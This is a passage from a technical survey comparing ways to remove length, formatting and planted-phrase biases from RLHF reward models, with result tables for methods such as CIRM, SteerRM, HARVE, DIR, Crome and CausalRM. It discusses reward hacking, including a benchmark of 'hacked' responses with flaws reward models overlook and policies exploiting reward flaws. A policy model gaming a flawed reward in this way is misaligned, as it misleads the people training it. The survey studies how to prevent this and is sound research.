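The researchers present CIRM as a way to avoid the usual trade-off, in which a correction helps when the better response is plain and hurts when it is showy. On these benchmarks, however, CIRM avoided the trade-off mainly by changing very little. A length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character from the score, improved FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench more. When the better of two responses had fewer characters, FsfairX was right 77.9% of the time unedited, 78.0% with CIRM and 85.1% with the penalty. Its overall accuracy was 86.7%,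 86.8% and 89.7% respectively. These benchmarks don't show how CIRM affects a language model trained on the reward model's choices, which the researchers tested separately.

With all these methods, someone must specify which biases to look for. *BiasReducer* (2026) partly automates this choice. It prepares edits for a fixed list of attributes, then selects which ones to apply to a new dataset based on the responses and their scores, without data on which responses people prefer. For example, if scores depend strongly on length but little on confidence, it applies the length edit. This is risky when longer answers are better, because accurate scores would then rise with length too.

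### Where in the network the bias lies

These studies edit different parts of the network. Fein and colleagues edit the final hidden state, while most of the features that Sun and colleagues identify lie in layers 1 to 3 of 32. Sun and colleagues searched only the ten lowest layers, because their autoencoders came from the base language model and reconstructed the later-layer activations of reward models poorly. The CIRM study searched every layer, and most of the neurons it identified were also in early layers. The main exception was word overlap in FsfairX.

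The findings are compatible. Early layers can detect a bold marker or a paragraph break, but that information affects the score only if it reaches the final hidden state and the reward head gives it weight. A strong correlation with a cue therefore shows where the network represents the cue, which may not be where the cue starts to bias the score.

A transfer test by Sun and colleagues supports this distinction. They took the ten features found in the Skywork model and removed them from five other reward models with the same base architecture. In Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, while Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. In a model built on the base version of Llama 3.1, Hard accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The models share features that detect formatting, but their later layers use them differently.

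An early edit affects everything that later layers do with the cue, including uses that may be legitimate, such as recognising where a block of code begins. A final-layer edit changes only the step from hidden state to score, and it guarantees equal averages. However, formatting and quality may already share directions by that layer.

### Gains on Hard and losses on Easy

The table gives the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points, for each method with results on all three splits. Local regression is an earlier correction that estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate.

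| Correction | Reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SteerRM | Average of six | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| SteerRM, features from the Skywork model | Average of five others | −17.7 | −3.6 | +12.1 |
| Subtracting the average difference | Average of six | −46.5 | −22.0 | +14.6 |
| CIRM | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Length penalty | GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
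| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Local regression | GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Local regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |

A style bias inflates accuracy on the Easy split, so a drop there does not necessarily mean that the edit damaged the model. The Normal split, where both answers have the same style, better indicates whether the model can still judge content. On Normal, SteerRM does little harm when it uses features found in the same model, but subtracting the average difference does a great deal of harm.

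The two length corrections do surprisingly well against the more elaborate edits. The length penalty raised Hard accuracy about as much as SteerRM did and slightly improved Normal accuracy, although the two results come from different reward models. Local regression made GRM almost neutral to style, with accuracies of 69.5%, 70.2% and 67.0% on the three splits. It overcorrected FsfairX, leaving Hard accuracy 20 points above Easy accuracy.

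RM-Bench is an unusually favourable test for such corrections because every correct and incorrect answer appears in all three styles. Length is therefore almost unrelated to correctness, so subtracting the part of the reward that length predicts removes little of the reward for quality.

Better training data has achieved far more than any of these edits to older models. SteerRM raised an older Skywork model from 47.3% to 56.5% on Hard, still 30 points below the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size. Curating the newer model's data took far more effort than an edit, but the gap suggests that the edits leave much of the bias in place.

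### Editing the reward head or fine-tuning the model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing editing with retraining. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that has a flaw a reward model might overlook. Most pairs concern law, policy and compliance. The hacked response cites invented court cases in one type of pair and drops appropriate qualifications such as "likely" in another. For these professional topics, GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions and kept their length and structure close to the originals.

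The two responses in each pair differ in quality, so they are not counterfactual pairs for a spurious concept. Equalizing their scores would be a mistake because the good response should score higher.

HARVE edits the reward head's weight vector w and leaves the rest of the network alone. For each reward model, Liu, Bo and colleagues choose the three or four types of flaw that it handles worst. Within each type, they keep only the training pairs in which the model scored the hacked response higher, and average the change in hidden state from good to hacked. With P as the projection onto the resulting directions, the new weights are

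w′ = w − αPw

At α = 1, this gives the same scores as deleting those directions from the hidden state, because (w − Pw)·h = w·(h − Ph). Liu, Bo and colleagues selected higher strengths, from 1.10 to 2.50. Above 1, the weight along each direction changes sign, so a feature that raised the score now lowers it. This is reasonable for invented citations, but treating length the same way would replace a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

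For comparison, they fine-tuned each reward model on the benchmark's 157 training pairs mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. The table shows how often the better response scored higher in their results, averaged over eight reward models.

| Version | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned, three general pairs per benchmark pair | 68.0% | 80.7% | 56.6% |
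| Fine-tuned, five general pairs per benchmark pair | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

HARVE was much better on the flaws it targeted, and fine-tuning with more general data was slightly better on the others. Liu, Bo and colleagues write that HARVE improved accuracy on the other flaws in all eight models, but their results show a decline in three. The advantage on RM-Bench depends heavily on one model, RM-Mistral, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. They report only the Hard split, so any loss of accuracy on the Easy split is unknown.

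The fine-tuning was probably too weak for a fair comparison. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, with the same low learning rate for all eight models. Three passes over 628 or 942 pairs, in batches of 16, gave only about 120 or 180 updates, and several models barely changed as a result. When more general pairs were added, which contain nothing specific to the benchmark, accuracy on the targeted flaws stayed the same or improved in every model. This suggests that the models needed longer training.

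The two methods also had different advantages. The strength of HARVE's edit was tuned separately for each model, and its directions came only from the model's worst types of flaw. Fine-tuning spread a fixed set of updates over every type. It also left the reward head frozen, which is the only part that HARVE changes. It used ordinary preference labels, with no tie labels or penalty on score differences, so the experiment provides little evidence about training for counterfactual invariance.

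Deleting a style direction defined by ordinary responses can make a reward model less accurate. Liu, Bo and colleagues found a general style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the good responses, then deleted it. Accuracy on the targeted flaws fell by 15 points in the smaller InternLM2 model, rose by almost 9 in GRM-Llama-3.2, and fell by 0.8 on average. Deleting the directions found from matched pairs raised average accuracy by 16.7 points.

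A more informative baseline would retrain only the reward head on the pairs that HARVE uses, with the learning rate tuned for each model. The hidden states would not change, so this would be a small logistic regression and take little compute. It would show whether HARVE's advantage comes from editing instead of training, or from changing the head by a larger amount.

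## Experiments that train reward models on counterfactuals or with invariance penalties

Counterfactual training and invariance penalties can remove most of a bias that researchers plant in the training data, with little or no loss of accuracy. They have worked less well on the length bias that real preference data produce. One method reduced that bias only slightly. Another removed it, but the reward model judged answers no better than chance both before and after.

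### Removing a planted phrase

Wang and colleagues tested their causal reward model on 1,727 examples in which the user suggests the correct answer but adds "I'm really not sure". They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before the chosen response 80% of the time and before the rejected response 20% of the time, so an ordinary reward model can learn that the phrase is a sign of a good answer. They used each reward model to train a language model built on Llama 3 8B, then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

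With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately, lowered it to 19.78%.

The theory of Veitch and colleagues probably explains why the conditional version worked. The researchers added the phrase after they knew which response was better, so the label influenced the text. In such data, an invariant score has to be independent of the phrase only among responses with the same label. A reward model that ignores the phrase can still give responses with the phrase a higher average score, because 80% of them are chosen responses. Only the unconditional penalty increases with this difference, so it works against the preference loss.

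The experiment provides little evidence about sycophancy itself, because the user's suggestion is correct in every prompt and "Yes, you are right." is always true. Supervised training had also taught the language model to use the phrase before reinforcement learning began, so the result shows how much each reward model reinforced an existing behavior. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the answers stayed correct.

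Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, measured reward accuracy directly. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier looks at the difference between the two hidden states of a pair, Δh = h_c − h_r, and predicts a label b, such as whether the chosen response is the one with the phrase. The reward model's loss then includes the term

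λ · (average of log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ))

Here q is the probability the classifier gives to a label, bᵢ is the true label of pair i, and bⱼ runs over the labels of all pairs in the batch. The term is large when the classifier gives much higher probability to the true labels than to labels from other pairs, so lowering it removes information about b from Δh.

DIR resembles the conditional penalty because Δh is always the chosen response minus the rejected one. If a model ranks every chosen response first, its rankings carry no information about b, even if the chosen response is usually longer. But if the chosen response were longer in every pair, b would never vary and the term would not reduce a length bias.

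To test for sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted the same phrase into part of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They then compared accuracy on natural test pairs and adversarial ones, in which the phrase precedes the worse response. In the hardest setting, 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it preceded the chosen response. The ordinary reward model scored 86.4% on natural pairs and 79.7% on adversarial ones, while DIR scored 87.2% and 86.2%. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the hidden state without targeting any particular bias, scored 86.4% and 84.0%. But when only 20% of the training pairs contained the phrase, InfoRM scored higher than DIR on adversarial pairs, at 86.6% against 85.1%.

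The formatting test of DIR shows that a small share of bad labels can create a strong bias. The training data combined about 71,600 ordinary pairs with a small set in which the two responses had the same text but the label favoured the formatted one. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

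Deleting the planted pairs worked equally well against the bias, with 49.0% and 52.5%. Li and colleagues argue that deletion harms the model, because it averaged 78.4% accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 84.5% for the biased model and 88.7% for DIR. It is hard to see why removing about 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, would lower accuracy by six points. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of these gaps.

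### When a penalty lowers accuracy

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a model with a smaller measured bias can still be much worse. They turned product and film reviews into preference data by asking whether each review was positive or negative and using the correct label as the chosen response. They filtered the training data so that all the positive reviews mentioned one topic, such as food in the Yelp restaurant reviews. A model could then learn to label any review positive if it mentioned food.

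The experiments trained language models against each reward model and measured how accurately the language models classified reviews. A bias score of zero means that mentioning a topic does not make the model more likely to choose either label. The table averages the results over the three topics in each dataset, ignoring the sign of the bias.

| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy, topic absent | Accuracy, topic present | Average size of bias |
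| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, ordinary | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp, conditional | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| Yelp, unconditional | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB, conditional | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| IMDB, unconditional | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Amazon, ordinary | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon, conditional | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |
| Amazon, unconditional | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |

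On Yelp, both penalties nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy by more than 25 points. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias by two thirds, but accuracy fell by about 14 points when the topic was absent and 16 when it was present. With two possible labels, a model that guesses at random is 50% accurate and has no bias towards any topic, so some of the conditional penalty's low bias on IMDB may come from poor classification. The unconditional penalty gave the highest accuracy on IMDB but left nearly two thirds of the bias.

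The best choice differs between the datasets, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Part of the reason may be that the conditional penalty was too strong on IMDB, where they set its weight at 0.3, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. A developer would need an unbiased test set to choose between the versions, because someone choosing by bias score alone would pick the conditional penalty every time.

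The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary reward modelling. The topic appears in the review, which is part of the prompt, so both candidate labels share it. A bonus for reviews that mention food would raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The harmful pattern is a preference for "positive" when food appears, and a penalty that compares overall scores between topics discourages that pattern only indirectly.

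### Length bias in real preference data

With ordinary preference data, DIR reduced the length bias far less than it reduced the planted biases. Li and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B with the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset. On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 for the ordinary model and 0.468 for DIR, which had the lowest correlation of the methods they tested.

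The chosen responses in this dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Li and colleagues conclude that reward models trained with the standard preference loss tend to learn a length bias even when the chosen responses are not longer. Part of the correlation with length may reflect content, since RM-Bench's concise answers leave out details that its longer ones include.

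They also trained on the HelpSteer3 data with the planted phrase and measured accuracy on RM-Bench's three splits. These are the results when 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correlation with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 72.8% | 39.9% | 0.48 |
| DIR against length | 88.7% | 72.4% | 44.3% | 0.42 |
| DIR against length and the phrase | 88.0% | 75.1% | 46.9% | 0.44 |

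The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 49 points to 44 with the length term and to 41 with both terms. Accuracy on Normal did not fall. But even the best model scored below chance on Hard, far behind the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

Correcting for length as well as the planted phrase weakened the correction for the phrase. Accuracy on adversarial pairs was 88.6% with a term for the phrase alone and 84.4% with a length term added, compared with 82.6% for the ordinary model.

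Wang and colleagues tested the causal reward model on length bias across many settings but reported no summary figures. They trained on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset for general instructions, and produced 60 language models by varying the number of length bins, the strength of the invariance penalty and the reinforcement learning settings. They trained another 56 with an ordinary reward model as a baseline, most of them with a fixed penalty per token subtracted from the reward. In a plot of response length and win rate against the starting model, both causal versions had a better trade-off than this baseline. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to the same prompt, those trained with a stronger invariance penalty ranked shorter responses higher. The experiment does not establish whether the strongest penalties removed the length bias or replaced it with a bias towards short answers.

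### Length edits that left accuracy at chance

Kim and colleagues made the largest set of edited pairs. From a public collection of 699,000 comparisons, they kept those in which the longer response was preferred and the lengths differed clearly, then drew 50,000 at random. GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 edited pairs from these, and an automatic check rejected fewer than 1% of them. Half of the edits changed a response's length but kept its content, while the rest kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting information.

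To find the comparisons that length had decided, they scored each pair again with a reference model, then repeated the comparison with the lengths matched. In 47% of the pairs, most of the length edits reversed the model's preference. If the model preferred a long response A to a shorter response B, but preferred B once A was cut to B's length, they added two training pairs. In the first, B is preferred to the shortened A. In the second, A is preferred to a version of A with the same length but worse content. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

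The first kind of label depends on the edits keeping all the useful content. If shortening A removed a helpful example, B could be better than the shortened A but worse than the full A. The label would be correct for the edited pair but would not show that the preference for the original A was a mistake.

The table compares an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model with two retrained versions, one with all its weights retrained and one trained using LoRA with the reward head frozen. The first row covers response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and includes only pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter response. Random guessing gives 50% in every row.

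| Test | Original | Retrained with LoRA | Fully retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 24.8% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 33.2% | 52.9% |

Full retraining removed the preference for long responses, but it also brought accuracy close to 50% everywhere, including on chat, where the original model did well. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. Average accuracy did not fall, but it was at chance before retraining, so the experiment can't show whether the method preserves a good reward model's ability to judge content.

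The RewardBench 2 results also appear to contain an error. Kim and colleagues list averages of 25.0% for the original model and 27.6% for the fully retrained one, but the original model's five category scores average 29.3%. Retraining therefore seems to have slightly lowered accuracy.

LoRA did not change the length bias. HARVE's fine-tuning baseline, which also combined LoRA with a frozen reward head, had little effect on several models. But LoRA is sometimes strong enough, since Wang and colleagues used it to train their causal reward models.

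Bharadwaj and colleagues provide better evidence that edited pairs can correct natural biases, because they compared their reward model with human judgements. After they fine-tuned the model on their rewrites of rejected responses, the average gap between its preference for the unwanted features and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Its rate of disagreement with the human majority fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

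### Recombined answers and targeted rewrites

RRM probably takes the least work to produce new comparisons, because it pairs answers with other prompts instead of rewriting them. In the original experiments by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. That model takes both responses as input and picks one instead of scoring each separately.

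Srivastava and colleagues reran RRM as a baseline for Crome. For Crome, they started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote answers to vary five qualities, which gave about ten new pairs for each original. Placing pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labelling them as ties added roughly one more. They kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original, similar to RRM's.

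The table shows accuracy for single-score reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. The first column uses held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column uses reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change the ranking. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its description because the original data were not public.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
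| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome also did best with two other base models. On RewardBench, it reached 80.8% with Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 78.2% for RRM and 72.7% for ordinary training. With Gemma 2 2B, Crome reached 72.5%, RRM 67.0% and ordinary training 65.5%. Crome was slightly less accurate on UltraFeedback, which is consistent with it not using cues that predict the labels only in that dataset.

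Most of Crome's advantage on altered text comes from higher accuracy in general. It beat ordinary training by 8.3 points on reWordBench, but also by 6.3 points on RewardBench, which contains the unaltered examples. From RewardBench to reWordBench, accuracy fell by 17.7 points with ordinary training, 17.8 with RRM and 15.7 with Crome. By this measure, RRM improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes, and Crome made it only slightly less sensitive.

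Gains were largest for safety, where Crome scored 84.1% with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 73.1% for RRM and 69.3% for ordinary training. On Chat Hard, a set of harder chat comparisons, RRM scored 69.2% and Crome 65.8%. None of these tests directly measures bias towards length or lists.

Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM in the version that reads both responses together fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a strong rewriting model, but changing the model removed at least half of the original lead.

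They also compared several kinds of tied pairs. Leaving out ties gave the worst results. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting a rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the rewrite and the chosen answer a tie. Both are good answers to the question actually asked, so these pairs can correct a style bias that applies only to relevant answers, which ties under unrelated questions can't do.

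### Learning separate representations

Two other methods split the hidden state into parts and give the reward head only one of them. CARD, by Ng and colleagues, uses labels for the spurious concept to determine what goes in each part. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which doesn't need these labels.

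CARD first trains an autoencoder that turns each text into two sets of variables and rebuilds the text from both. An HSIC penalty, like that used in the nonlinear erasers, enforces independence between the first set and the concept. A small network then learns to predict rewards from the first set alone. CARD therefore performs a kind of erasure before it trains the reward model.

Ng and colleagues tested whether the reward model still works when the link between the concept and the correct answer changes. In one training set, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually appeared with correct answers. In another, made from Amazon shoe reviews, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied these links in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy.

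| Reward model | Lowest accuracy, phrase | Lowest accuracy, review topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Causal reward model | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly more robust than the causal reward model in this comparison, but the result does not show which is better for a modern reward model, because Ng and colleagues rebuilt the causal reward model on BERT, a much smaller and older network than the Llama 3 8B used in the original experiments. CARD's accuracy of 60% to 63% would also be too low for most uses.

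Separating the variables seems to explain only a small part of CARD's accuracy gain on the shoe reviews. A reward model that read both sets of variables had a worst-case accuracy of 55%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model, and restricting it to the first set added only five points. The restriction had a much larger effect on bias, reducing the average from 0.42 to 0.15.

CausalRM also uses an autoencoder, but applies it to the final hidden state. The autoencoder produces a "causal" part, which the reward head reads, and a "non-causal" part. A second head is trained to predict the preferred response from the non-causal part, and its training signal is reversed so that the network learns to remove information that predicts preferences from that part. Another loss term limits how much information the causal part can carry.

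This design has a weakness in principle, because nothing in the loss identifies length as spurious. If longer responses win more often, length predicts preferences, so the reversed signal pushes length out of the non-causal part. The autoencoder still has to rebuild the hidden state, which encourages it to store length in the causal part, where the reward head can use it.

Even so, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in a public dialogue dataset, then to 30% of each in the test data. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on clean data, while CausalRM's fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%. The limit on how much information the causal part can carry probably helps, since InfoRM, which has a similar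 limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points.

On clean data, CausalRM was on average 1.7 to 2.6 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model across maths and dialogue, on both familiar and new datasets. But on the harder maths problems of the MATH dataset, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4%.

CausalRM's scores for correct maths solutions hardly varied with length, while the other models scored long solutions lower. But the solutions were to different problems, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. The ordinary model may therefore have scored long solutions lower because its confidence in the answers was lower. Comparing short and long solutions to the same problem would be a better test of length bias.

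### What the identifiability proofs assume

Ng and colleagues prove that CARD's first set of variables is identifiable, meaning the data determine it up to an invertible transformation. Other methods come with different mathematical claims, and each claim depends on conditions that real preference data may not meet.

| Method | Claim | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARD, with concept labels | The data determine the variables that are independent of the concept | The text contains all the hidden variables, and the probability of every event that involves the other variables changes with the concept |
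| CARD, without concept labels | The data determine the variables that all annotators care about | Each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and annotators differ enough |
| Crome | The learned weights approach the true ones, even with many spurious attributes | Attributes are either present or absent, edits change exactly one quality, and qualities don't cause spurious attributes |
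| DIR | The model's preferences reveal no more about the bias than its hidden states do | Reducing the estimate guarantees a reduction in bias only if the classifier is accurate |

In the version without concept labels, the variables that annotators share are the right ones only if no spurious attribute appeals to every annotator. If all annotators preferred longer responses, for example, length would be indistinguishable from a sign of quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their experiments on text cover only the version with labels.

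Crome's theorem assumes that improving an answer never changes its spurious attributes. Srivastava and colleagues note in the same paper that a clearer answer may also be longer, and give this as a reason to add tied pairs. The theorem therefore explains how the method works in a simplified case but does not guarantee its results on real text.

DIR's bound can also be misleading, because a poor classifier may miss length information that remains in the hidden states, just as the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's study missed information that remained.

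The causal reward model's penalty is designed only to produce independence, which doesn't guarantee invariance. Yang and colleagues support CausalRM's split with the design of its loss and experiments, not with an identifiability theorem.

### Planted and natural biases, named and unnamed attributes

The table compares results from these experiments. "Named" means the training method received labels or edits for the attribute the test measures.

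| Method | What the test measures | Planted? | Named? | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal reward model, conditional | Prompts on which all 50 samples contain the phrase | Yes | Yes | 92.7% | 19.8% |
| DIR | Accuracy lost when the phrase precedes the worse answer | Yes | Yes | 6.7 points | 1.0 point |
| DIR | Preference for bold text (ideal: 50%) | Yes | Yes | 89.0% | 51.2% |
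| CausalRM | Accuracy lost because of the phrase | Yes | No | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
| DIR | Correlation of score with length | No | Yes | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Length edits by Kim and colleagues | Accuracy when people prefer the shorter answer | No | Yes | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Crome | Accuracy lost on altered text | No | No | 17.7 points | 15.7 points |

Planted phrases are easier to remove than natural biases such as length. A planted phrase is always the same string of words, and researchers can label it without error. It also has almost no connection with the quality of the rest of the answer, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. Length is tied to content, and it is uncertain how much it should affect the reward. A large drop in a planted bias therefore shows that a training method can work, but it is a poor guide to how much natural bias the method would remove.

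Most of the methods that require the bias to be specified in advance were tested only on the attribute the model was trained to ignore. CARD's tests vary how strongly the attribute predicts the right answer, but they use the same attribute. None of these experiments tests whether suppressing one cue makes the model rely more on another, as could happen with pronouns and names.

RRM, Crome and CausalRM are meant to work on attributes that nobody has listed. CausalRM's result with the planted phrase is the strongest evidence that this works, although it tested only one simple phrase. Crome's reduction was much smaller, but it covers a wide range of changes that its training never targeted. In the original reWordBench experiments, training on paraphrases alone roughly halved the accuracy lost to other kinds of changes on chat prompts. A direct penalty on score differences may therefore generalise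 better than Crome's mixture of pairs, but the comparison is uncertain because those experiments used different models and training data.

### Costs, and the missing comparison with erasure

Methods that rewrite answers are resource-intensive mainly because they generate so much text. Crome produces about 11 new pairs for every original pair before filtering, and Kim and colleagues produced about 19. Training Crome's reward models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, took 10 to 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 80 to 128 GPU-hours. SteerRM needed only 500 pairs and no such training run.

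Penalty methods need no rewritten text. For length, a program can compute the labels. DIR adds only a two-layer classifier to ordinary training, and Li and colleagues say the extra computation is not prohibitive. Searching for good settings may take more computation. The causal reward model's length experiment alone tested 15 combinations of number of bins and penalty strength.

None of the main experiments on the causal reward model, Crome, Kim and colleagues' length edits, CARD, DIR or CausalRM applies a concept eraser to a finished reward model trained on the same data. The nearest baseline is a length penalty, which Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues subtract from an ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. This corrects a finished model's score, but subtracts a fixed amount per token regardless of how much length raises that score.

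Concept erasure would be easy to test in the planted-phrase experiments. A program can create exact counterfactual pairs by inserting or deleting "Yes, you are right." without changing another word. Researchers could find the difference-of-means direction from a few hundred such pairs, delete it from the ordinary model's final hidden state, and measure accuracy on the same natural and adversarial test pairs as DIR. Training the model with a penalty on score differences within the same counterfactual pairs would then show whether retraining adds anything beyond erasure. Until someone tests both methods on one model, differences between published results for erasure and counterfactual training could come from the models, the data or the biases studied, as well as from the methods.

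## What happens when a policy is optimised against the corrected reward

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning instead search for responses that score highly, so a flaw that affects few test responses can affect most of the responses the search finds. For example, an edit that equalises the average reward of two styles can still leave one with a wider spread of rewards, and that style can then receive nearly all the top scores.

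Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving the policy (the language model in training) away from its starting point π₀. The best policy for this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If β = 0.5 and one response scores one point more than another, optimisation multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt has no effect on the policy. Doubling every score changes the policy, even though it leaves the rankings, and therefore benchmark accuracy, unchanged.

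Erasure can change the scale of the scores in this way. When Fein and colleagues deleted the position directions from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses shrank from 10.7 points to 6.9. If all the scores shrank evenly, a policy would train as if β were about 50% higher, so it would stay closer to its starting point. A developer who checks for this change can correct it by rescaling the scores.

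Reward model benchmarks still partly predict how well a policy will perform. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. These correlations are loose enough that a correction could easily look harmless on a benchmark but do damage in training.

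### Best-of-64 tests of null-space projection

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of the five reward models selected its highest-scoring response before and after the edit. To find the length direction, they compared the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then tested the edit on 512 other prompts. These were ordinary responses that could differ in other ways too, so the direction could include more than length.

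Among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the selected response is about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than average at a correlation of 0.10, and about a tenth at 0.04.

For four of the five reward models, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the responses selected after the edit, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the AllenAI model, the win rate was only 46.2%, even though the edit brought its length correlation close to zero. Of the four stronger models, it also lost the most accuracy on RewardBench 2, so its length directions probably contain information about quality.

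On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the old DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points each. Their scores had hardly varied with length on these problems, so the edit had little to correct.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Removing the correlation between score and length across a whole dataset can create a length bias within each prompt. Suppose two responses to a simple question have 100 and 200 words and both score 0, while two responses to a request for an essay have 300 and 400 words and both score 2. Length makes no difference to the score on either prompt, so the reward model has no length bias. But across all four responses, the score rises by 0.8 points per hundred words. Subtracting this trend changes the scores to −0.8 and −1.6 on the first prompt, and to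 −0.4 and −1.2 on the second. The overall correlation is now zero, but the shorter response scores higher on both prompts.

Local regression, a correction by Huang and colleagues that subtracts a length trend estimated across all prompts, had a similar effect. On the AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and the win rates against responses selected by the uncorrected model.

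| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, projection | Correlation, local regression | Win rate, projection | Win rate, local regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
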